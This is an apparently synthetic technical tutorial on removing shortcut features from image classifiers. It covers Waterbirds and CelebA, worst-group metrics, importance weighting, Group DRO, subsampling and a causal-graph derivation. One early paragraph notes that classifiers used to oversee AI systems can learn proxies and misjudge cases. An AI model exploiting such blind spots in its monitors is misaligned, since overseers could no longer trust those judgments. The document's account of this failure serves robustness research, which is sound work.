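# Removing shortcuts from image classifiers: invariant learning, contrastive learning, auxiliary labels and robust training compared

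## What a shortcut is and how its removal is measured

An image classifier is a model, now almost always a neural network, that assigns a label such as "waterbird" or "landbird" to a picture. It learns from a training set of pictures that people have labelled. Shortcut learning is a failure in which the network predicts the label from something that merely accompanies it in those pictures. If most cows in the training set stand on grass and most camels on sand, a network that classifies the ground will label most of those pictures correctly, but it will call a cow in the desert a camel. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo et al., 2024) lists real cases, including medical models that depended on hospital identifiers and image classifiers that relied on a photographer's tag.

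The same failure matters for the oversight of AI systems. A classifier that judges whether a system's behaviour is honest or harmful can learn a proxy that matches the intended concept only in the training data. It will then misjudge cases where the proxy and the concept differ.

### Waterbirds

Much of the research uses one artificial dataset. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made Waterbirds by cutting birds out of the photographs in CUB, an annotated collection of bird pictures, and pasting them onto scenes of ocean, lake or forest. The task is to tell waterbirds (seabirds such as gulls and puffins, and waterfowl such as mallards) from landbirds (all the rest). In the training set they put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. *ExMap* (2024), a paper on one of the later methods, lists the resulting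 counts:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

In Waterbirds, the label is the kind of bird and the background is the shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but whose link with it can change when the classifier is used. The bird's own appearance is the core feature, which stays linked to the label in every setting that matters. All images that share one label and one shortcut value form a group, so Waterbirds has four groups. Counterexamples, also called minority or bias-conflicting samples, are training images in which the shortcut predicts the wrong label. In Waterbirds, these are the 184 landbirds on water and the 56 waterbirds on land.

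A classifier that uses only the background, predicting "waterbird" when there is water and "landbird" otherwise, is right on 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95.0%. Always predicting "landbird" would give 76.8%. The background classifier is wrong on all 240 counterexamples, including all 56 waterbirds on land. Those 56 images have little effect on average accuracy because they are 1.2% of the data. A classifier that got only those 56 wrong would reach 98.8%.

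Ordinary training has the same weakness, because it also relies on an average. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the baseline for every method in this field, minimises the average loss over the training images, where the loss is a number that grows as a prediction gets worse. When Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues trained ResNet50, a standard image network, with ERM, it reached 97.3% average accuracy on test images but 60.0% on its worst group, waterbirds on land. The 40% error rate on that group lowered the average by less than half a percentage point. A network can rely on a shortcut to a greater or lesser degree, and this one must have used the bird as well as the background, because a network that used only the background would have scored 0% on the worst group.

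CelebA, another common dataset, is a collection of celebrity faces. The usual task is to predict whether the hair is blond, with gender as the shortcut. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images are of blond men. The ERM network of Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues had an accuracy of 94.8% on average but 41.1% on the worst group.

In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) use CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, to predict whether a patient has any pathology. The smallest group has 506 of the 167,093 training images. They attribute the difficulty of this task to unequal numbers of images per label and per attribute, not to a correlation between label and attribute, so a good score on it is weak evidence that a method removes shortcuts.

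### What counts as a shortcut

Researchers use the word "shortcut" in slightly different ways. Makar, Packer and colleagues (2022), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, apply it to input features that are easy to represent and predictive in training, but whose association with the label changes under relevant shifts in the data. Steinmann and colleagues call such an association a spurious correlation, and call it a shortcut only once a model bases its decisions on it. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* stated in May 2026 that the field still had no unified formal definition.

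Steinmann and colleagues point out that a feature's relevance depends on the task. Someone sorting the same photographs by habitat would treat the background as the core feature and the bird as the distraction. The pixels alone don't determine which feature is the core one, so every method needs that information from another source. It may come from a shortcut label (an auxiliary label that records, for example, the background of each training image), from data collected under several different conditions, or from an assumption about which features networks learn first.

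The counterexamples, if there are any, also provide some of this information. Overlap is the condition that every combination of label and shortcut value occurs in the training data. In the notation of Makar and colleagues, with Y for the label and V for the shortcut label, any pair of values with P(y)P(v) > 0 must also have P(y, v) > 0. Waterbirds meets this condition, although one combination has only 56 images. Without its 240 counterexamples, bird type and background would match in every image, so a classifier that recognised the background would fit the data as well as one that recognised the bird.

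Makar and colleagues also define an unconfounded distribution, an imagined version of the data in which label and shortcut are independent. If Waterbirds kept its totals for birds and for backgrounds but lost the correlation between them, about 825 of its 1,113 waterbirds would be on land. The actual number is 56, so each of those images has to represent roughly fifteen.

### Why networks take the easy feature

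Simplicity bias is the tendency of standard training to rely on the simplest feature that predicts the label, even when a more complex feature predicts it as well or better. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested for it with images that stacked a handwritten digit on a photograph. Zeros always appeared with automobiles and ones with trucks, so either half was enough to predict the label perfectly. The trained networks used only the digit. Shuffling the digits across images reduced performance to chance, while shuffling the photographs made essentially no difference. In synthetic data, the networks relied on the simplest feature even when it was less predictive than the others. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label)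 from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). They drew images with a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the label, and varied the sizes. The image classifier ResNet-18 favoured the larger shape, and at a size ratio of four it did so even when the larger shape was less predictive. Backgrounds usually cover more pixels than the objects in front of them, which may be much of the reason networks use them.

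### When the core feature suffices, and when it is noisier than the shortcut

A confound is the link between the shortcut and the label in the training set. The core feature that accompanies it may or may not be fully reliable, and what a method has to achieve depends on which is the case.

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that the core feature alone determines the label in Waterbirds, where it is the bird's body, and in CelebA, where it is hair colour. Write s(x) for the core feature of an image x. Once s(x) is known, the shortcut, such as the background in Waterbirds, adds no information about the label y, so p(y | x) = p(y | s(x)) both in training and in use. The best predictor for the training data therefore ignores the shortcut and is also the best predictor everywhere else.

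When the core feature is noisier than the shortcut, however, the most accurate rule can be to follow the shortcut. Suppose the two labels are equally common, the bird's visible shape indicates the right label in 80% of images (the rest are blurred or mislabelled), the background does so in 95%, and the two err independently. When they disagree, the background is right with odds of 0.95 × 0.20 to 0.05 × 0.80, or nearly 5 to 1, so the most accurate rule is to follow the background every time. This gives 95% accuracy, compared with 80% for following the bird's shape. In a place where the background matches the label in only 5% of images, the background rule's accuracy drops to 5%, while the shape rule's stays at 80%. Colored MNIST, a set of tinted digits with some labels flipped at random, is the usual test case for this problem.

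This case is harder because ERM is working as intended: it looks for the best predictor for the training distribution, and that predictor uses the shortcut. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) explains that the shortcut supplies information that the core feature cannot. More data and better optimisation only bring the network closer to this predictor. Held-out images from the same source also favour the shortcut, so ordinary validation selects a model that uses it. Removing the shortcut also lowers accuracy, by 15 points in the example, for as long as conditions stay as they were in training. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves such a trade-off for regression, where relying on the spurious feature can improve performance on data from the training distribution.

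Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, express relative noise as the ratio of the core feature's noise variance to the shortcut's, σ²_core / σ²_spu. They varied this ratio in simulations with 3,000 training points, always giving the counterexamples extra weight. Raising the ratio had little effect on small models' performance on the worst group, but models large enough to fit every training point relied more on the shortcut as the ratio rose.

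A classifier can rely on a shortcut even when a core feature is sufficient to predict the label. Puli and colleagues reproduce this failure in a model simple enough to analyse. The label y is +1 or −1. One input coordinate equals y exactly, so a perfect classifier needs only that coordinate. Another holds the shortcut, which agrees with y 90% of the time and is multiplied by ten, and 298 more hold random noise. A linear model trained on 1,000 such examples fitted all of them, but its accuracy was under 40% when the researchers reversed the correlation so that the shortcut agreed with y only 10% of the time. Accuracy was still below chance after 50,000 passes through the data, so stopping training early does not explain the failure.

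Their explanation uses the margin, which is the model's output for an example multiplied by the true label. On data that a linear boundary can separate, gradient descent tends towards the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1. If the shortcut is multiplied by ten, a small weight on it is enough to reach that margin. The shortcut gives the wrong label for the counterexamples, but these are few, and with enough noise coordinates the model can fit each one by its own random noise. The counterexamples then add almost nothing to the training loss and stop pushing the model towards the core feature. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues found the same pattern of errors, which they call memorising, in large models trained on Waterbirds and CelebA, where the smallest groups had zero training error and the highest test error.

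Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, argue that the margin only partly explains why networks rely on shortcuts. They analyse linear networks on clustered data, with most images in clusters defined by the shortcut. The error along each direction i in the data shrinks during training as exp(−ηλᵢt), where η is the learning rate, t is time, and λᵢ is larger for directions that belong to bigger clusters. Training therefore fits the shortcut first. The shortcut also keeps more influence on the output after training has converged, provided the images within a cluster vary, and this can persist under a penalty that controls the margin. The theory covers only linear networks; the support for ResNet-18 on real images is experimental. In both accounts, a solution that uses only the core feature exists and fits the training data, and a method has to steer training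 towards it. If the core feature is noisy, a solution that uses only that feature fits the training data less well, and the method has to favour it anyway.

### What to measure

Worst-group accuracy is accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst. Average group accuracy is the unweighted mean of the group accuracies, which Yang and colleagues call adjusted accuracy. AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive image (a waterbird, say) above a random negative one, with ties counting half, so random guessing gives 0.5. Its value depends on how the shortcut relates to the label in the test set. The two are independent in a balanced test set, and their training correlation is reversed in an inverted one.

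Three imaginary classifiers show how much the measures can disagree. The first uses only the background. The second recognises birds perfectly but gives the background priority. It scores waterbirds on water highest, then landbirds on water, then waterbirds on land, then landbirds on land, with its decision threshold between the second and third groups. The third uses only the bird, answers yes or no, and is right 85% of the time in every group. With a 95% correlation between bird and background in training, and the same correlation reversed in the inverted set, the classifiers score as follows.

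| | Background only | Background first, then bird | Bird only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at training proportions | 95% | 95% | 85% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 0% | 0% | 85% |
| Average group accuracy | 50% | 50% | 85% |
| AUROC, training correlation | 0.95 | 0.998 | 0.85 |
| AUROC, balanced | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| AUROC, inverted | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.85 |

The bird classifier ranks last on both measures that keep the training correlation. This is easy to miss in published tables, because "average accuracy" often means accuracy at training proportions. The Waterbirds test set is balanced by background, but the 97.3% average that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues report weights each group by its share of the training set rather than equally.

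Worst-group accuracy is the standard measure, but it has several weaknesses. It gives the same 0% to the two background classifiers, although one of them contains a perfect bird recogniser. It also depends on a single group, which is often small. In a test group of 56 images, each image would move the score by 1.8 points. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues balanced their validation and test sets partly for this reason, and note that they could do so only because they were making the images themselves. A group can also be hard for reasons unrelated to the shortcut, such as more labelling errors. Finally, the measure can't be used for an unlabelled shortcut, because the labels are needed to define the groups.

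Across the models that Yang and colleagues trained, average group accuracy rose with worst-group accuracy, but precision on the worst class tended to fall. Precision is the share of images given a label that truly belong to that class. In X-ray screening, this would mean finding more of the sick patients in the neglected group but also raising more false alarms.

Average group accuracy is steadier, but high accuracy on some groups can hide low accuracy on another. Scores of 100%, 100%, 100% and 40% average to 85%, the same as the bird classifier above. AUROC doesn't depend on a cut-off, which is useful when two classifiers differ mainly in where they set it. For the same reason, AUROC can be perfect even when the classifier in use fails on a whole group. If every waterbird scores above every landbird but the cut-off is above the scores of waterbirds on land, AUROC is 1.0 and worst-group accuracy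 is 0%. An inverted test set is the most sensitive to remaining reliance on the shortcut, but it should be used with a balanced test set, because a classifier that had learned the shortcut backwards ("land, therefore waterbird") would score 0.95 on the inverted set.

The choice of measure also affects which model a researcher gets, because it is used to decide when to stop training. Yang and colleagues compared stopping rules on six datasets against an oracle that always stopped at the best worst-group accuracy. Stopping at the highest overall accuracy lost 15.0 points of worst-group accuracy on average, and 30.9 on CheXpert. Stopping at the highest overall AUROC lost 8.4 points. The best simple rule was to stop when accuracy on the worst-performing class was highest, which requires no shortcut labels and lost 1.8 points.

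## Rebalancing the data and training for the worst group

The 56 waterbirds on land have too little influence on an average loss, so the obvious remedy is to increase their influence. If every training image has a shortcut label, we can calculate the size of the increase with simple arithmetic.

### Weights that remove the correlation

The aim is to minimise the average loss under the unconfounded distribution, but the training images come from the confounded one. Importance weighting corrects for this mismatch. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, give the general rule: to estimate an average over a distribution q from samples of another distribution p, multiply each sample's value by q(x)/p(x). Here, a label y and a shortcut value v occur together with probability P(y, v) in the training data, and with probability P(y)P(v) in the unconfounded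 distribution, where they are independent. Waterbirds on land look the same in both, as does every other group, so the weight depends only on these probabilities:

u(y, v) = P(y)P(v) / P(y, v)

Makar and colleagues prove that this weighted training loss is an unbiased estimate of the loss under the unconfounded distribution, and that the best predictor for that distribution uses only the core feature. Overlap matters because if a combination of y and v never occurs, P(y, v) is zero and there is no image to weight.

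Suppose a dataset's two labels are equally common, its two shortcut values are equally common, and the shortcut agrees with the label in 90% of images. Each of the two groups that follow the shortcut then holds 45% of the images, and each of the two groups of counterexamples holds 5%. The weight is 0.25 / 0.45 = 0.56 for an image that follows the shortcut and 0.25 / 0.05 = 5 for a counterexample. At 98% agreement, the weights are 0.25 / 0.49 = 0.51 and 0.25 / 0.01 = 25. In both cases the counterexamples have half of the total weight, so the shortcut no longer helps to predict the label.

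Reweighting increases the variance of the estimate, because half of it now depends on a few images and their chance peculiarities affect it more. A standard measure of this effect is the effective sample size, (Σu)² / Σu², which is the number of equally weighted images that would give an equally precise estimate, provided the loss varies about as much in every group. For a dataset of 10,000 images, it shrinks as follows.

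| Agreement between shortcut and label | Counterexamples | Weight of each | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000 | 5 | 3,600 (36%) |
| 98% | 200 | 25 | 784 (8%) |
| 99.9% | 10 | 500 | 40 (0.4%) |

When labels and shortcut values are both balanced, the effective share of the sample is 4ρ(1 − ρ), where ρ is the rate at which they agree. A dataset of n images has n(1 − ρ) counterexamples, so the effective sample is at most four times that number. Adding 10,000 images that follow the shortcut would barely change the effective sample. Makar and colleagues add an independence penalty to the weighted loss partly to reduce this variance. In Waterbirds, the weights are 14.7 for a waterbird on land, 5.2 for a landbird on water, and below 1 for all other images, which leaves an effective sample of about 1,190 of the 4,795 images.

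In principle, the weights also work when the core feature is noisier than the shortcut. In the earlier example, the bird's shape is right in 80% of images and the background in 95%, and an image gets a weight of 0.53 if its background matches the label and 10 if it doesn't. When shape and background disagree in the weighted data, the odds that the shape is right are 0.05 × 0.80 × 10 to 0.95 × 0.20 × 0.53, or about 4 to 1, so the most accurate rule is now to follow the shape.

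### Repeating images and discarding them

Upweighting multiplies an image's loss by a weight, while upsampling uses the weight to set how often the image enters a training batch. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) notes that the two are equivalent in expectation. Subsampling discards images at random from the larger groups until every group is the size of the smallest. This leaves 224 images in Waterbirds (four groups of 56) and 5,548 of 162,770 in CelebA.

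In most experiments, every group gets the same total weight, so an image's weight is proportional to 1/P(y, v). This matches u(y, v) when labels and shortcut values are balanced, but on Waterbirds it makes one waterbird on land count as much as 62 landbirds on land, compared with 19 under u(y, v).

### Group DRO

Weights based on group sizes take no account of how hard each group is to learn. Group DRO, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, changes the weights during training according to the losses. Others had proposed the objective before, and Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues applied it to large networks and gave it a more stable training algorithm. They consider every test distribution that mixes the training groups in some proportion, and minimise the loss on the worst of these mixtures. A mixture's loss is a weighted average of the group losses, so it is highest when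 the mixture consists entirely of the worst group. With θ for the network's parameters and L_g(θ) for the average training loss on group g, the objective is

min_θ max_g L_g(θ)

Computing every group's full loss at each step would be slow. The researchers therefore replace the maximum over groups with a maximum over weights q_g in the sum Σ_g q_g L_g(θ), where the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. The algorithm repeats three steps:

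1. Draw a group g at random, draw a training image from it, and compute the loss ℓ on that image.
2. Multiply q_g by exp(η_q ℓ), where η_q is a step size, and rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Update the network by θ ← θ − η_θ q_g ∇ℓ, an ordinary gradient step scaled by the group's weight.

Suppose the four Waterbirds groups start with equal weights, η_q is 0.1, and the loss is 2.0 on waterbirds on land and 0.1 on each of the other groups. After one draw from each group, waterbirds on land have a weight of 0.29 and the others 0.24 each. If the losses stayed the same for twenty such rounds, the weight on waterbirds on land would reach 0.94. In practice, the extra weight reduces that group's loss, and its weight stops growing once another group has a higher loss.

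An earlier algorithm picked the group with the worst average loss at each step, and the researchers found it unstable in some settings. They prove that the error of their version falls in proportion to 1/√T for convex losses, where T is the number of steps, but this guarantee doesn't cover neural networks, whose losses are non-convex. Their version's running time is within 5% of ordinary training.

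If the loss were convex, some choice of fixed weights would always reproduce the Group DRO solution. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues show with a two-point example that this can fail for non-convex losses. Group DRO finds a compromise with a worst-case loss of 0.6, but every weighted average is lowest at a setting where one of the points has a loss of 1.0. A weakness of Group DRO is that a group's weight q_g rises with its loss, whatever the cause. If one group contains many mislabelled images, the algorithm will concentrate on it even though no shortcut is involved.

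A low training loss on a small group may also not carry over to new images. In a heavily regularised Group DRO network for Waterbirds, accuracy fell by 15.4 points from training to test on the smallest group but by only 1.0 on the largest. The researchers therefore add an allowance for the expected gap, which depends on the number n_g of training images in the group:

min_θ max_g { L_g(θ) + C/√n_g }

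They choose the constant C on validation data. At C = 2, the best value on Waterbirds, the allowance is 0.27 for waterbirds on land and 0.03 for landbirds on land, so training continues to favour the small group even after its training loss has dropped somewhat below the others. Adding the allowance raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA. Average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

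The benefit of Group DRO depends heavily on regularisation, which limits how closely the network fits its training data. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues used early stopping and weight decay, which adds a penalty λ‖θ‖² on large parameters. Their worst-group test accuracies for ResNet50 were as follows.

| | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, Group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
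| Standard training to convergence | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong weight decay | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| One pass through the data | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| Best settings on validation data | 63.7% | 91.4% | 47.8% | 88.9% |

At its best settings, Group DRO had an average accuracy 3.5 points below ERM's on Waterbirds and 2.0 points below on CelebA. Upweighting the small groups, with a similar search for good settings, gave worst-group accuracies of 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, so most of the gain over ERM came from balancing the groups. Group DRO's changing weights and size adjustment together added 3.4 points on Waterbirds and 5.6 on CelebA.

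### Why a large network can defeat both methods

After standard training on CelebA, Group DRO was no better than ERM. The network had fitted nearly every training image, including the 1,387 blond men. When the loss on every image is close to zero, the worst-group loss and any weighted average are too. Both objectives are then close to zero whether the network recognises hair colour or relies on gender and has memorised the exceptions. The failure was only partial on Waterbirds, where Group DRO still gained 17 points.

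Byrd and Lipton had already found that weights lose their effect as training goes on. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with class weights from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights changed the predictions early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data, the share of test images classified as dogs had no clear relation to the weights. Networks with different weights (each represented by a majority vote over nine runs) gave a test image the same label 82% of the time on average, compared with 78% for networks that differed only in their random starting point. A replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), reports consistent results.

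The shape of the loss explains much of this. For an image that the network classifies correctly with a large margin m, the usual logistic loss is close to e^(−m). A weight of 25 turns this into e^(−(m − 3.2)), the same as reducing the margin by 3.2. That is a large change early in training, but if a network can fit all its training data, further training keeps increasing the margins, and a constant 3.2 matters less and less. For linear models, theory shows that training reaches the same maximum-margin boundary whatever the weights.

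Many solutions fit the training data perfectly, and Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues argue that training favours the one that requires the least memorising. They analyse a linear model much like that of Puli and colleagues, with noise coordinates that allow memorising and training that tends towards small weights. Each memorised image needs extra weight on its particular noise. A model that uses the shortcut has to memorise only the counterexamples, so the extra weight it needs grows with their number. A model that uses a noisy core feature has to memorise every image on which noise makes that feature misleading, which is a constant fraction of the whole dataset.

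When counterexamples are few enough, a model has less to memorise if it relies on the shortcut. The researchers prove that when at most one image in 2,001 is a counterexample, and the core feature is much noisier than the shortcut, a sufficiently large model gets at least two thirds of its worst group wrong. A model with no noise coordinates, and so no means of memorising, can keep its worst-group error below one quarter if trained on enough reweighted data. The argument depends on the core feature being noisy. Using a perfect core feature requires no memorising, so reliance on the shortcut would need another explanation, such as the shortcut's large scale in the model of Puli and colleagues.

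The same researchers tested the effect of model size on real images, using the reweighted loss throughout. On CelebA, the narrowest version of a small ResNet reached 74.4% accuracy on its worst group, while wide versions that fitted every training image fell below 40%. On Waterbirds, they trained linear classifiers on random combinations of features from a pretrained network. A classifier with 90 combinations reached 73.4% on its worst group, while those large enough to fit every training image reached at most 57.6%. Larger models had better average accuracy on both datasets.

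Strong weight decay and early stopping help because they prevent a perfect fit. Some training images must then keep a substantial loss, and the objective determines which ones. With strong weight decay on Waterbirds, the ERM network of Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues classified only 35.7% of its worst group's training images correctly, whereas Group DRO reached 97.5%. Regularisation alone therefore makes the shortcut problem worse, as the ERM columns in the table show. Weight decay also limits the margins, so the importance weights keep some of their effect. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, sets no such limit, and Byrd and Lipton found that it did not restore the effect of the weights. They also object that tuning weight decay is a strange way to control the weighting, since the theory of importance weights gives no rule for how strong the penalty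 should be.

Subsampling removes training images from the larger groups until all groups are the same size. A model that relies on the shortcut then has to memorise half of the images, so the shortcut loses its advantage. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues found that a wide network trained on a balanced 3.4% of CelebA reached 84.9% accuracy on its worst group, 10.5 points more than the narrow network trained on all the data with reweighting. Average accuracy was almost the same.

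*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) gives a further reason. The position of a maximum-margin boundary depends on the outermost examples of each group. If the features have heavy tails, a large group will contain more extreme examples than a small one simply because it is larger, and these extreme examples push the boundary towards the small group. Cutting all groups to the same size removes this imbalance.

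### Simple balancing as a challenge to Group DRO

In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021), Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues tested whether Group DRO improves on plain balancing. They used Waterbirds, CelebA and two text datasets, tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method, and ran each combination five times. They chose the best settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data. They also tested class reweighting, which balances only the class labels and so needs no shortcut labels for training.

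| | Shortcut labels in training | Waterbirds | CelebA | Mean of four datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 85.5% | 79.7% | 73.5% |
| Class reweighting | No | 86.1% | 82.9% | 76.2% |
| Group reweighting | Yes | 87.6% | 84.3% | 78.4% |
| Group subsampling | Yes | 89.1% | 85.6% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 87.1% | 86.9% | 80.5% |

On the two image datasets, the differences between subsampling, group reweighting and Group DRO were within the margin of error. Subsampling took 5 minutes per pass through the data, compared with 39 for Group DRO.

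The ERM row is perhaps more surprising. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues measured 63.7% for ERM on Waterbirds, but Idrissi and colleagues got 85.5% with the same type of network. Group DRO's advantage over ERM shrinks from 27.7 points to 1.6 on Waterbirds, and from 41.1 to 7.2 on CelebA. Much of the change is probably due to a wider search for settings. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues always used batches of 128 images, while Idrissi and colleagues got their best ERM runs on Waterbirds with batches of about 4. Large gains over ERM in the literature may therefore be partly due to a poorly tuned baseline.

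The best training settings are consistent with the memorisation explanation. On Waterbirds, group reweighting did best with about 3 passes through the data and Group DRO with about 6, both with very strong weight decay. Subsampling did best with a hundredth of that weight decay and about 175 passes. When the researchers ruled out early stopping and allowed only the weakest weight decay, mean worst-group accuracy fell by 12 points for group reweighting, 10.3 for Group DRO and 1.5 for subsampling.

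Idrissi and colleagues add that reweighting with early stopping is close to subsampling. In three passes through Waterbirds, a sampler that draws equally from each group makes about 3,600 draws from the 3,498 landbirds on land. Because it draws with replacement, the network sees only about 64% of these images, while each waterbird on land appears about 64 times.

Group DRO was clearly better on one of the text datasets, MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence contradicts another and the shortcut is a negation word such as "never". Its worst-group accuracy was 78.0%, compared with 69.6% for group reweighting. Only about 7% of the training examples contain a negation word, so the network has to learn other features for the rest. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing is too drastic here because it discards most of the data to remove a mild correlation. Image datasets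 with a rare shortcut, such as a watermark on a few per cent of the pictures, could behave similarly, but these experiments included none.

Shortcut labels were more useful for choosing between trained networks than for training them. When the researchers selected settings by average validation accuracy, which requires no shortcut labels, Group DRO's mean fell by 14.9 points to 65.6%. ERM scored 73.5% with a validation set that had shortcut labels. Class labels may partly substitute for shortcut labels, because the worst-class stopping rule worked well for Yang and colleagues.

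### Choosing which images to keep

Discarding data has since become its own research topic, because training on fewer images saves computing time. In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained networks on selected parts of ten datasets. They compared random selection, group-balanced selection and selection by difficulty, which needs no shortcut labels. Their main difficulty score measures how far a first network's predicted probabilities are from the true label. The worst-group accuracies below are for selections of 40% of the data.

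| | Random | Group-balanced | Hardest images | Easiest images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 58.2% | 83.3% | 74.6% | 30.2% |
| MetaShift | 73.8% | 78.5% | 78.5% | 58.6% |
| CelebA | 58.9% | 71.1% | 38.3% | 79.0% |
| NICO | 44.0% | 40.0% | 44.0% | 32.0% |

Group-balanced selection beat random selection on seven of the eight image datasets, but lost on NICO and on both text datasets, including MultiNLI. Balance was only partial, so a large gain did not require equal groups. Forty per cent of Waterbirds is 1,918 images, of which at most 240 can be counterexamples. Difficulty was a much less reliable basis for selection. Choosing the hardest images helped on Waterbirds, where many of them are counterexamples, but on CelebA the easiest images gave more than twice the worst-group accuracy of the hardest. Someone without shortcut labels would not know whether to choose the easiest or hardest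 images.

Equal group sizes were not enough in very small selections either. When Dharmasiri and colleagues drew the same number of images from each group, choosing the hardest images gave results that were no better, and often worse, than choosing random or easy ones. The images with the highest difficulty scores are often mislabelled or very unusual, which is a concern for methods that use difficulty to find counterexamples and give them extra weight.

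Such detection can still work on Waterbirds. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) flags suspected counterexamples by how sensitive the trained network is to changes in the image, and rebalances the data accordingly. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, even though the procedure flagged about twice as many images as there were counterexamples. Extra weight on an ordinary image does little harm, so missing a counterexample is the worse mistake. The accuracy gain comes from a single run on one dataset. *DDB* (2025) instead balances the groups by generating additional images with a diffusion model, so that the network doesn't train on the same few counterexamples over and over.

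Group DRO remains a standard baseline, but recent tables contain less new evidence about it than they appear to. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) lists it at 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA. Both figures and their error margins match those from 2019, so they are probably not from new runs. *SAGE* (2026) lists Group DRO at 89.9% and 88.9%, compared with 92.9% and 88.3% for a method that retrains only the last layer. These scores also come from benchmarks whose validation sets contain enough counterexamples to tune on. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) kept the training data's strong correlation in their validation data, as would happen if someone set aside part of a skewed dataset. They found that this left too few counterexamples to choose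 settings reliably.

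## Using shortcut labels and a causal graph

Reweighting removes the correlation between label and shortcut from the training loss, but it doesn't directly limit what the network encodes, and it makes the loss depend heavily on a few counterexamples. Makar and colleagues therefore also use the shortcut labels to add a penalty on the representation, the vector a network computes from an image just before its last layer. The penalty grows as the distribution of representations for images with one shortcut value moves away from the distribution for images with the other. Whether the penalty helps or harms depends on how the images and labels were generated, so the method starts with an assumption about that process.

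### The graph and the test distributions it allows

The assumption is a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first would change the second. The label Y and the shortcut V both have arrows to the image X. In Waterbirds, the picture depends on both the kind of bird (Y) and the kind of background (V). Y and V are correlated because of something outside the graph, such as where the photographers worked. Neither causes the other, since moving a gull to a forest doesn't make it a landbird. Y affects the image only through the core feature X*, here the bird's appearance. Makar and colleagues also assume that some function, which nobody has to know in advance, recovers X* exactly from the image.

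With this graph, the probability of the data splits into four factors:

P(Y) · P(V | Y) · P(X* | Y) · P(X | X*, V)

The method is meant to cope with a change in the second factor, P(V | Y). The family of test distributions contains every distribution that changes this factor and keeps the other three as they were in training. For example, 95% of waterbirds might appear on water in one member, 50% in another and 5% in a third. The overall share of waterbirds stays fixed. The family excludes a new species of waterbird, which would change P(X* | Y), and a new type of camera, which would change P(X | X*, V).

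A classifier's risk on a distribution is its average loss on that distribution. A classifier is risk-invariant if its risk is the same on every distribution in the family. This property is weak by itself, since even a classifier that gives every image a 50% chance of being a waterbird has it. The aim is to find the risk-invariant classifier with the lowest risk, called the optimal risk-invariant predictor.

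The unconfounded distribution, written P°, is the member of the family in which V is independent of Y. Makar and colleagues prove that the best predictor for P° is also an optimal risk-invariant predictor. The argument has three steps:

1. Under P°, the background tells us nothing about the bird. Once we know X*, the rest of the image adds no information about Y, so the best predictor is P(Y = 1 | X*).
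2. The risk of a predictor that uses only X* depends only on P(Y) and P(X* | Y). Both are the same throughout the family, so the predictor is risk-invariant.
3. A risk-invariant predictor with a lower risk would have that lower risk on every member of the family, including P°. This is impossible, because the predictor from step 1 is the best one for P°.

We can therefore work with one known distribution instead of many unknown test distributions, and use the importance weights to estimate the loss on that distribution from the training data.

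Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, apply the same graph to text and derive how far the ideal predictor for the training data is from the invariant one. With logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)), and v for the shortcut value of the input x,

logit P_train(Y = 1 | x) = logit P(Y = 1 | X*) + log [ P_train(v | Y = 1) / P_train(v | Y = 0) ]

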